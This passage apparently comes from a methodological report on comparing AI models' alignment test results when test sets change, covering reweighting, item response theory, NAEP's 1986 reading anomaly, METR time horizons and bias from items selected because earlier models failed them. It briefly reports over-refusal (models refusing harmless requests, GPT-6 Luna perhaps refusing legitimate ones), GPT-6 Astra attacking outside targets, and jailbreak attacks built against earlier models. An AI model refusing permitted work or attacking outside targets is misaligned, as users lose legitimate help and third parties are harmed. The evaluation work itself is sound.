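Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same problem when they reweighted one model's stored responses to estimate how another would score. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the method still ordered only 47% of model pairs correctly, compared with 94% for scoring fresh responses with a calibrated grader. A high effective sample size shows only that a few items don't dominate the estimate, not that the stored data cover the responses the other model would give.

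Other researchers use embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) reweighted questions on clinical knowledge to resemble questions on college medicine. The resulting model comparisons closely matched those from the real college medicine questions. The clinical knowledge questions overlapped much less with questions on medical genetics.

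Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, predicted how four CodeLlama models would score on one collection of coding problems from their stored results on another. Their average error was about 1.1 points on a 100-point scale of similarity to reference solutions. But the two collections seem to have been almost equally hard. Linear regression, one of their comparison methods, missed by −0.5, −2.2, −3.4 and +0.9 points when predicting in one direction and by exactly the opposite amounts in the other. Using the old average without weights would produce the same pattern, with an average error of about 1.7 points. The weights may therefore have removed only about 0.6 points of error. When the researchers estimated the weights with a Gaussian mixture model instead, the error grew to 29 points or more.

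Text features can also miss what makes an item hard. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, used GPT-4.1's results on a set of competition maths problems to predict its results on altered versions. The predictions were too optimistic, especially for alterations that changed the logic of the solution. Yet the original problems and those harder variants overlapped almost completely in most of the simpler text representations they tried. Alignment items have the same weakness. For example, how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets depended heavily on what may have been a single sentence about internet access in a long prompt. Lin and colleagues propose adding a margin for what the features leave out, but the evaluator has to assume how strongly the omitted factors affect the results.

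Weights that are more accurate on average can still give a worse estimate of the failure rate, because the estimate depends only on how much weight falls on the failed items. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) demonstrates this with images of beans. When the test shifted towards images the model found hard, the estimated weights were too low on the images it got wrong, so the estimated error rate was 8 to 10 points too low. Recalibrating the classifier made the weights more accurate overall but the error estimate worse. Alignment tests often shift towards harder items too. The same mistake would understate how often the old model would have failed the new test, and could make a real improvement look like a regression.

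If the old items are still usable, the evaluator can test the estimated weights before relying on them. To do this, the evaluator runs the new model on the old items, reweights those results to the new mix, and compares the reweighted score with the model's actual score on the new set. A large difference rules the weights out, but a close match is weaker evidence, because the old model may have failed on different items.

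## Putting items of different difficulty on one scale

Reweighting stored results works badly when the recorded features of an item don't show how hard it is. Educational testers instead estimate each item's difficulty from the record of who passed it. Their method, item response theory (IRT), puts test-takers and items on one scale, so an examiner can compare two people who took different tests.

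### Levels and difficulties

In the standard version, each model has a level θ, and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance that the model passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1 as the model's level rises and passes through 0.5 where level and difficulty are equal. With a discrimination of 1, the log-odds of passing (the logarithm of passes divided by failures) equal the level minus the difficulty.

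Discrimination sets how steep the curve is. If an item has a discrimination of 2, a model half a point above the item's difficulty passes 73% of the time and a model half a point below passes 27%. At a discrimination of 0.5, the rates are 56% and 44%, so the item hardly separates the two models.

In an alignment test, a difficult item is one on which most models misbehave, such as a harmful request in a convincing disguise. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, and the evaluator tests the old model on items of difficulty 0 and the new model only on items of difficulty 2.

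| Pass rate | Old items (difficulty 0) | New items (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (level 1) | 73% | 27% |
| New model (level 1.5) | 82% | 38% |

The evaluator sees 73% for the old model and 38% for the new one, so the new model looks worse, although it is half a point better on the common scale.

Those two numbers aren't enough to determine the gain. The log-odds of 38% are −0.5, which is equally consistent with a model at level 1.5 on items of difficulty 2 and a model at level −0.5 on items of difficulty 0. The evaluator needs one more cell of the table and can get it in two ways.

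**Anchor items** are items kept in successive test sets to connect their scales. If the new test includes some of the old items and the new model passes 82% of them, its log-odds on these anchors are 1.5. The old model's were 1.0, so the new model has gained half a point. The new model's log-odds on the new items are −0.5, which is 2 points lower than on the anchors, so the new items are 2 points harder.

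**Link models**, which are tested on both the old and the new items, supply the same information. If the old model still runs, it can be tested on the new items. It would pass 27% of them, which is log-odds of −1, again half a point below the new model's −0.5. A third model at level 0.5 would also work. It would pass 62% of the old items and 18% of the new ones, a drop of 2 points in log-odds. The new items are therefore 2 points harder, which puts the new model at −0.5 + 2 = 1.5.

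When all the items in a set are equally difficult, this is the same calculation as a log-odds link between whole-test scores, but the two differ when difficulties vary. On a test with half its items at difficulty −2 and half at 2, a model that improves from level 0 to level 1 raises its pass rate from 50% to 61%, and the log-odds of its overall score rise by only 0.45. Estimating each item's difficulty separately recovers the full one-point improvement.

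The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every level and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Its unit is also arbitrary. Someone has to choose both, and readers can't interpret a level of 1.5 without knowing how they were chosen.

Anchors also have to be hard enough. If a model passes half of 200 items of discrimination 1, the standard error of its estimated level is 0.14. If it passes 98% of them, the standard error is 0.5, as large as the gain in the example.

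### The 1986 reading scores

An anchor item works only if it is still the same question for the people or models who take it. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US students aged 9, 13 and 17, learned this in the 1980s, after using anchors for years. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, recounts that after its first mathematics test in 1972–73, NAEP released about half the questions and kept the rest to use again in 1977–78.

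NAEP's 1986 reading results showed a steep fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Officials thought the fall was too large to be real, and NAEP delayed the report. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) quotes NAEP's director as saying that if the fall were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither the states nor commercial test publishers had seen a similar decline.

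The testing service that ran NAEP examined possible causes, including that some students had taken the test on the day the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected NAEP's changes to the test, but did not have the data to estimate the effect of those changes.

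An outside panel also blamed the test, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). The panel noted that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions, which may have hurt weaker readers most. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and pointing to the move away from phonics. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

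NAEP settled most of the question in 1988 by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to new samples of students. According to the follow-up report, summarised in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), scores probably fell so far in 1986 because students met the 1984 questions in a different context. The real decline was slight, and by 1988 students were back at their 1984 level. Zwick (1992), who worked on the follow-up, attributes the apparent drop partly to changes in the order and context of the items.

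The report described the 1986 results as still "not fully understood" and advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". NAEP never added the 1986 results to its trend. The official table, *Student proficiency in reading, by percentile and age*, gives 9-year-olds an average of 210.9 in 1984 and 211.8 in 1988, with no column for 1986.

NAEP then ran two separate tests. According to Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, the main test could follow new ideas about teaching, while the trend test kept the same booklets and procedures. When NAEP updated the trend test in 2004, it gave the old and new versions side by side, and the results differed by only a few points.

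The order of items matters less for AI models, because each item usually starts a fresh conversation. But every item comes with a system prompt, tools and time limits, and a change to any of these can affect all the anchors. If a new system prompt lowered the log-odds on every anchor by 0.5, the new model in the example would appear not to have improved. IRT can't separate the prompt's effect from a real change in the model, so the evaluator has to run one model under both sets of conditions, as NAEP did with its students.

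### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The research group Epoch AI uses a version of IRT to compare models that took different capability tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each whole benchmark as a single item and use the model's score in place of its chance of passing. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because models that took several connect the benchmarks to one another.

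A computer then adjusts the levels, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's level is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, so that test alone would make the progress between them look small. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

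Ho and colleagues checked how well the fitted numbers reproduce the real scores. The fitted numbers account for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors are systematic. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tend to do the opposite. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

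An index built with item response theory (IRT) can add new tests without a break in the series. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) needed a stable measure of capability for *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, but the company Artificial Analysis rescales its composite index whenever it revises the benchmarks. So they fitted an IRT model to the benchmark scores, with GPT-4o fixed at zero.

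### METR's new tasks

The evaluation group METR measures difficulty with a clock. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's formula for a task that takes a person t minutes is

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t

where α and β are estimated for each model. The time horizon is the t at which the log-odds are zero. Human time should in principle keep the scale fixed when the tasks change, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) offers a test of that. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the set from 170 to 228. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again.

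| Model | Old task set (minutes) | New task set (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these shifts are within the old margins of error, but the older models moved down and the newer ones up. GPT-5's horizon went from 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's to 61 times as long on the new tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

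METR had also moved to new test software, so it ran five models on the old tasks under both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software, but METR attributes only a small part of the overall shift to the software change. It could not repeat the estimates for all 33 of its earlier models, partly because some were no longer available.

The scale is least reliable at the top, where few tasks are hard enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. A month later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the statistical model shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

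In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for an AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty follow any rising curve, and found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere.

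Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The GPT-4 estimates are in the flat part on both task sets, so the drop from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may represent only a small change in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted held-out results better than a straight-line model on all twelve of their measures. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, its estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. But they don't challenge the exponential trend, and when they plotted the models' levels directly, the rescaled result almost matched METR's chart. METR's numbers seem to rank capability well even where the horizons in minutes are misleading.

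They also found that repeated runs add less information than they appear to. When one model ran the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. An evaluator who runs ten anchors a hundred times each therefore learns a lot about those ten items, but much less than they would learn from a thousand different items.

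### Is alignment one dimension?

All these uses rely on describing a model with one number. That works fairly well for capability, because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too, but it works less well for alignment.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied IRT to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. They estimated a level for each model on each benchmark, then looked for underlying properties that explain why levels on some benchmarks rise and fall together. One property explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

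| Property | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

They are confident that there are at least two properties but less sure of the third. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its group. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but neither belongs with the other refusal tests. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

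OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Many models with good scores for refusing harmful requests seem to just refuse more of everything.

That kind of refusal can raise an average safety score. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and one penalises refusing harmless ones. Suppose a new model refuses both kinds of request 10 percentage points more often, and its other two scores stay the same. Five scores rise by 10 points and one falls by 10, so the average rises by 5 points, although the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

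A scale can fit the data well without measuring alignment. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging them with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, 25 items were enough to reproduce the models' ranking almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79). But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would rank first. To tell whether alignment improved, an evaluator needs at least two scores, one for refusing harmful requests and one for answering harmless ones.

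Estimating item difficulties and discriminations also takes many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. A statistical penalty on extreme values raised this to 68%. A developer who tests five models would do better to borrow item estimates from a large public study or to assume that all items discriminate equally. The data contradicted that assumption on all eight benchmarks, however.

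### When items change their relative difficulty

IRT assumes that items keep their relative difficulty from one model to the next. More generally, it assumes that a model at a higher level has a better chance of passing every item. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 in three of OpenAI's content categories and worse in six. Unless this pattern is due to chance or grading errors, a single level for each model can't explain it.

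An item can become easier without any change in what the test is meant to measure. NAEP used the same science question about acid rain between 1978 and 1988, and students got better at answering it. Kolen reports the likely explanation that acid rain had been in the news. If that question had been the only anchor, students nationwide would have seemed to improve at science.

Safety training changes the relative difficulty of items on purpose, because a developer who finds that a model fails in one category trains the next model on similar cases. Suppose all the anchors have difficulty 0, and half are about violence and half about fraud. The old model, at level 1, passes 73% of each. After training aimed at violence, the new model passes 95% of the violence anchors and still 73% of the fraud anchors. Its overall pass rate is 84%, which puts it at level 1.67, even though its level rose by 2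 on violence and did not change on fraud.

The error then spreads to later models. Suppose the new items are all about fraud and have a true difficulty of 2. The new model passes 27% of them, and because the evaluator believes the model is at level 1.67, they estimate the items' difficulty as 2.67. A third model that is no better than the old one at anything would also pass 27%, so the evaluator would place it at 1.67 too, as if it had received the new model's training.

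Something similar happened when Paraschou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to show less gender bias. On their test on physical appearance, the model's level rose by about 1.3 points on the clear questions and fell by about 0.6 on the ambiguous ones, if we treat the questions within each half as equally difficult.

The simplest check is to calculate the gain separately from each category's anchors. In the violence and fraud example, the gains are 2 and 0, so an average would be wrong for both categories. A second check, which needs more models, is to estimate the item difficulties once from older models and once from newer ones, then plot one set against the other. If the assumption holds, the points lie close to a straight line. Items far from the line have become easier or harder relative to the rest and shouldn't serve as anchors. The evaluator should still report the results on them,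 because the model's behaviour may really have changed on those items.

A third check is whether one model's pattern of passes and failures fits the scale. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones doesn't fit, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this check on HarmBench by telling models in the system prompt to be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only in the harm category where they were weakest.

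| | Caution on every item | Caution in one category |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged by the pattern of answers | 35% | 90% |
| False alarms among unaltered models | 10% | 10% |

The check works well for catching changes confined to one category, which is what narrow safety training would produce. It mostly misses changes that affect every category, but those raised the models' levels by a median of 1.69 points, so they are easy to see by comparing levels. The experiment used prompts, so it doesn't show how well the check would work on models whose training had changed.

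Difficulty can also be measured without using the tested models' results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that IRT estimates depend heavily on which models and benchmarks go into them. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate what an item demands, for example in logical reasoning, from 0 to 5 or more, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 items. Those ratings don't change when a new model is trained. The rubrics cover capabilities, but someone could write similar ones for alignment, such as how clearly the user has ruled out the harmful action. However, a measure that is independent of the tested models can still track difficulty poorly, as METR's human completion times do between 2 and 30 minutes.

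If the categories disagree, the evaluator can keep a separate scale for each, with its own anchors. The test for each scale need not be long. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of their three properties. These tests ranked models they had held back much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. They caution that the same items may not stay informative for future models, so the anchors will need replacing before every model passes them.

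## Test items chosen because earlier models failed them

Once recent models pass most of a test, evaluators need harder items. The quickest way to find some is to run a current model on many candidate prompts and keep the ones it fails. Selecting items this way makes that model look worse than it is, so a later model looks better by comparison even if it is no better overall. The bias remains even if both models are run on identical items, because it comes from how the evaluator chose them.

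### What one screening run does

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 candidate prompts. The old model fails each of 900 prompts with probability 0.05 and each of the other 100, its weak spots, with probability 0.80, so its overall failure rate is 12.5%. The evaluator runs the model once on every prompt and keeps the prompts it fails. On average, this leaves 125 prompts, 45 from the 900 and 80 from the 100.

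| | Failure rate on all 1,000 prompts | Failure rate on the 125 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, screening run | 12.5% | 100% |
| Old model, run again | 12.5% | 53% |
| New model sharing half the old one's weak spots | 12.5% | 30.5% |
| New model with unrelated weak spots | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Worse new model with unrelated weak spots | 25% | 25% |

When the old model runs again, it fails 64 of the 80 prompts from its weak spots but only about 2 of the other 45, or about 53% of all 125. The fall from 100% is regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. The model failed those 45 prompts by chance the first time, so it rarely fails them again. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would show no such fall.

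The further gap, from 53% to 12.5%, arises because most of the 125 prompts were selected for being hard for the old model in particular. For a new model with unrelated weaknesses, they are no harder than a random sample. More screening runs widen this gap. If the evaluator keeps only the prompts that the old model fails twice, about 66 remain, and the old model fails 77% of those on a third run, while the new model still fails 12.5%.

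The last row of the table is the dangerous case, because that model fails twice as often as the old one overall but less than half as often on the selected prompts.

A few selected items can distort a larger test. Suppose the evaluator adds the 125 prompts to 875 new ones chosen at random, and reuses the stored screening responses as the old model's baseline. The old model's recorded failure rate is then 23.4%. Rerunning it on all 1,000 prompts would give 17.6%, and an equally good model with unrelated weak spots would fail 12.5%.

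For this reason, the old model is also a poor basis for converting scores between test sets. Its failure rate is 12.5% on the full pool but 53% on the selected prompts. Scaling by that ratio would convert the new model's 12.5% on the selected prompts to 2.9% on the full pool, where its true rate is also 12.5%.

### The replicated image test

Computer-vision researchers encountered regression to the mean when they rebuilt ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new version, ImageNet-v2, than on the original. The researchers had tried to match the two sets on how clearly each photograph shows its labelled object, which they measured by the share of human annotators, about ten per image, who agreed with the label.

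Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in that measurement. The new photographs came from a pool with many unclear images. When ten people give an image from such a pool a high score, the score is probably too high by chance, whereas the same score for an original ImageNet photograph is probably accurate. So the new set contained more unclear images than its scores suggested.

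They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will come up heads every time. No analysis of those ten flips can distinguish these fair coins from the rigged ones, but ten more flips would.

When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators look at each image, the new set's apparent 2-point advantage in clarity became a deficit of nearly 5 points. After they corrected for the bias, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6. These images were selected using human judgements instead of a model's failures, but the remedy is the same. Researchers should measure the items again after selecting them, and leave out the measurements they used for the selection.

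### When the items fit one model's weaknesses

Fresh measurements don't help if the items really are harder for one model than for others. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language tests with each of 18 models, removing the examples that simple classifiers could solve using that model's internal representations. The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter.

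Filtering test examples with a model hurt that model's results more than other models' results. When the researchers tested models on examples filtered with the same base model, the models nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose. The researchers saw signs of the same effect in a test whose examples people had written to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most other models did about as well as guessing, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. Some of the changes in rank are probably noise, since the hardest filters left all the models with similar scores.

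These were small models by today's standards, but a similar problem turned up in August 2026. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 multiple-choice items from Ukraine's examinations for judges. To remove those a model could answer without seeing the question, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders, and dropped every item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku picked the right option 20.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, picked it 51.5% of the time.

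The filter did detect something models have in common. Eleven of twelve models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% on the rejected items without seeing the question. So when one model fails a set of items, their difficulty is partly shared by all models and partly specific to that one, as in the middle row of the table. An evaluator can't work out the proportions from the screening model's score alone.

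Selecting items that models pass biases the comparison the other way. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused, which could raise those families' scores. To check for this, the paper compares 15 models from the five families with three from outside. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 (9.06 against 9.36) and treats this as evidence against an advantage for the models used in filtering. That is weak evidence, because Opus 4.1 may be the safer model. A difference between the five families and the outside models would be just as hard to interpret, since the outside models may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to the filter.

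### OpenAI's selected tests

Published alignment metrics often use test items chosen because earlier models failed them. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around its existing models' failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes its simulated mental-health conversations the same way, and one of its factual accuracy tests consists of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error.

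How much this selection matters depends on which models failed the items. If both models in a comparison were released after the items were chosen, neither was used to choose them, though the older one may share more weaknesses with the model that was. If the developer then updates the set with items the current model failed, that model is put at a disadvantage, which makes its successor look better by comparison.

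The largest gaps come from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI used attacker models that it had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
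| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI acknowledges the selection effect, saying that low scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the card, reports the cybersecurity figures of 91.5% and 59% without that explanation.

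OpenAI also took half the prompts in each category from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, to address the worry that Astra had merely learned to recognise the attackers it trained against. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two halves, but we can work out a lower limit on Astra's refusal rate for the unfamiliar attacker. Astra let through 2.7% of the high-risk biology attacks. Even if all the successful attacks came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra refused about 95% of that attacker's prompts. The same calculation gives at least 83% for cybersecurity, the category where Astra did worst.

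The precaution doesn't remove the selection effect, because OpenAI says the unfamiliar attacker was also trying to beat past models. The attacks were therefore aimed at GPT-5.6 Sol or related models, not at Astra. A fair test would also include attacks developed against Astra.

Regression to the mean can't explain much of the biology gap, since 94% of the high-risk attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest of the gap comes from some combination of better refusals and attacks that suit the older models. A separate test in the card suggests that the improvement in biology is partly real, since the failure rate on severe biology requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra. The evidence in cybersecurity is mixed, because the failure rate on a test called Production Chat rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Neither test measures how Astra would do against attacks built for it.

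The comparison among the three GPT-6 models is more reliable because none of them was a past model when OpenAI built the set. Astra refused more attacks than GPT-6 Sol in every category, by 5 to 17 points. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

### Faulty items collect in selected sets

Screening for failures also picks up faulty items. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 candidates are faulty, and the grader marks any answer to them as a failure. All 20 would be selected, so their share would rise from 2% of the pool to 14% of the selected set. A new model that fails 12.5% of the sound items would then appear to fail 25% of the set, and more than half of its recorded failures would come from the faulty items.

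This bias works against the new model and can hide an improvement. It gets worse as models improve, because real failures disappear while faulty items remain. The effect can be large. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 152 cases from three public physics benchmarks and attributed four to the model and the other 148 to the benchmark or the grader. Removing flawed questions and fixing the grading raised average scores by 46 points.

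Alignment items are probably at least as prone to this, since people often disagree about what a model should do. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more of the examples that human annotators had disagreed about. They couldn't tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. An evaluator should therefore have people read the selected items before using them, even if nobody has time to check the whole pool.

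### Remedies

The easiest precaution is to rerun the screening model on the selected items and publish only the second score. In the example, this lowers the old model's failure rate from 100% to 53%. Rerunning removes regression to the mean, but the items still target that model's weak spots, so the evaluator should also mark in the results table which model was used for screening. Ovcharov goes further and reports results only from models that played no part in the selection.

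Selecting prompts with several old models puts each one at less of a disadvantage. If two equally good models with unrelated weak spots each screen the pool, and the evaluator keeps every prompt that either one fails, each model fails about 31% of the set on a rerun, compared with 53% when one model screens alone. With five models the figure is about 19%. But the set also grows, from 125 prompts with one model to 487 with five, which is nearly half the pool and not much harder than a random sample. Keeping only prompts that at least two models fail would give a harder set, but would favour weaknesses that models share. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining several screening models, but warn that this wouldn't remove the disputed items.

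Another remedy is to keep a random sample of prompts that hasn't been filtered by any model's results. If the old and new models both fail 12.5% of it, the evaluator knows that the gap on the hard items came from selection. About 200 prompts are just enough to detect a halving of that rate, but rarer failures require far more prompts.

An evaluator can learn more from the same effort by also keeping some of the prompts that the old model passed. Suppose the evaluator keeps all 125 failures and a random fifth of the 875 passes, and counts each of those passes five times. On a rerun, the old model fails about 66 of the 125 failures and 12 of the 175 passes. With the weights, that is about 125 failures per 1,000 prompts, which is its true rate. The new model's weighted rate is also 12.5%. The test still has plenty of hard items to study, and these probability-ratio weights keep the comparison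 fair.

A selected set doesn't always exaggerate an improvement. In August, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations that users had flagged and on a representative set of conversations heavy in factual claims. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower on both. Perhaps few of the flagged errors were GPT-5.5 Instant's own, or the flagged topics are hard for every model. Without the representative set, readers couldn't have known that the flagged set didn't exaggerate the improvement.

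When random samples contain too few failures, the evaluator can build hard items from each model in turn. Both models screen the same pool, and then both run on both selected sets. For two equally good models with unrelated weak spots, the failure rates are:

| | Items the old model failed | Items the new model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 53% | 12.5% |
| New model | 12.5% | 53% |

Either column alone would show a large difference between two equally good models. The fair comparison is between the two 12.5% figures, where each model is tested on items chosen because the other failed them. If the new model failed half as often, its figure would be about 6% and the old model's would still be 12.5%. The effort spent finding failures also has to be equal, because a year of attacks on the old model and a week on the new one would bring the bias back.

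In a second jailbreak test, OpenAI used attackers that automatically adapted to each model's answers during a conversation, so every model faced attacks fitted to it. The attackers had several attempts, and a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than the earlier models on this test too. OpenAI based the attackers on its earlier red-teaming, in which people and models look for ways to make a model misbehave, so their starting strategies may still suit older models better. Even so, Astra's lead here is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the gap between 5.8% and 97.3%.

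## Judging and reporting the adjusted change

An adjusted change is still an estimate. In the two-category example, the new model's failure rate is 1.8 points lower than the old one's on the old test's mix. To decide whether that is a real improvement, the evaluator needs to know how much the figure would vary across repeated measurements.

### Items, generations and clusters

Part of the variation comes from the choice of items and part from the model's varying responses. If a test has n items and the model attempts each one K times, the variance of its failure rate is

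V_items / n + V_runs / (nK)

where V_items measures how much the failure probability differs between items, and V_runs is the average of p(1 − p) over items with failure probability p.

In a large pool of prompts like those in the screening example, the old model fails each prompt with probability 0.05 for 90% of the pool and 0.80 for the other 10%. For this pool, V_items is 0.051 and V_runs is 0.059.

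| Test | Responses to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, once each | 200 | 2.3 points |
| 200 items, ten times each | 2,000 | 1.7 points |
| 2,000 items, once each | 2,000 | 0.7 points |

For the same grading work, new items reduce the error far more than repeated runs do. Repeated runs are more useful when only those 200 items matter, as with a fixed basket. The first term then disappears, and ten runs per item reduce the error to 0.5 points.

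Both terms assume that the items are independent, but evaluators often write several variations on one scenario, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail the others. With m items per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the old test's 200 agent tasks were 20 scenarios with ten variations each, and ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 3.7. The standard error of the 20% failure rate would rise from 2.8 points to 5.4, the same as for 54 independent tasks. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Miller introduced confidence intervals and cluster-adjusted standard errors for AI test scores in 2024.

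Replies in one conversation also form a cluster. OpenAI simulates conversations about emotional reliance and measures the share of the model's messages that break its policy. That share rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, yet OpenAI found no statistically significant regression. A sevenfold rise can be consistent with chance if a few conversations produced most of the failures.

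### Comparing the models item by item

When both models take the same items, the evaluator can compare their results item by item instead of comparing two totals. Suppose the new model fails 38 of the old test's 1,000 items and the old model fails 56.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 936 | 8 |
| Old model fails | 26 | 30 |

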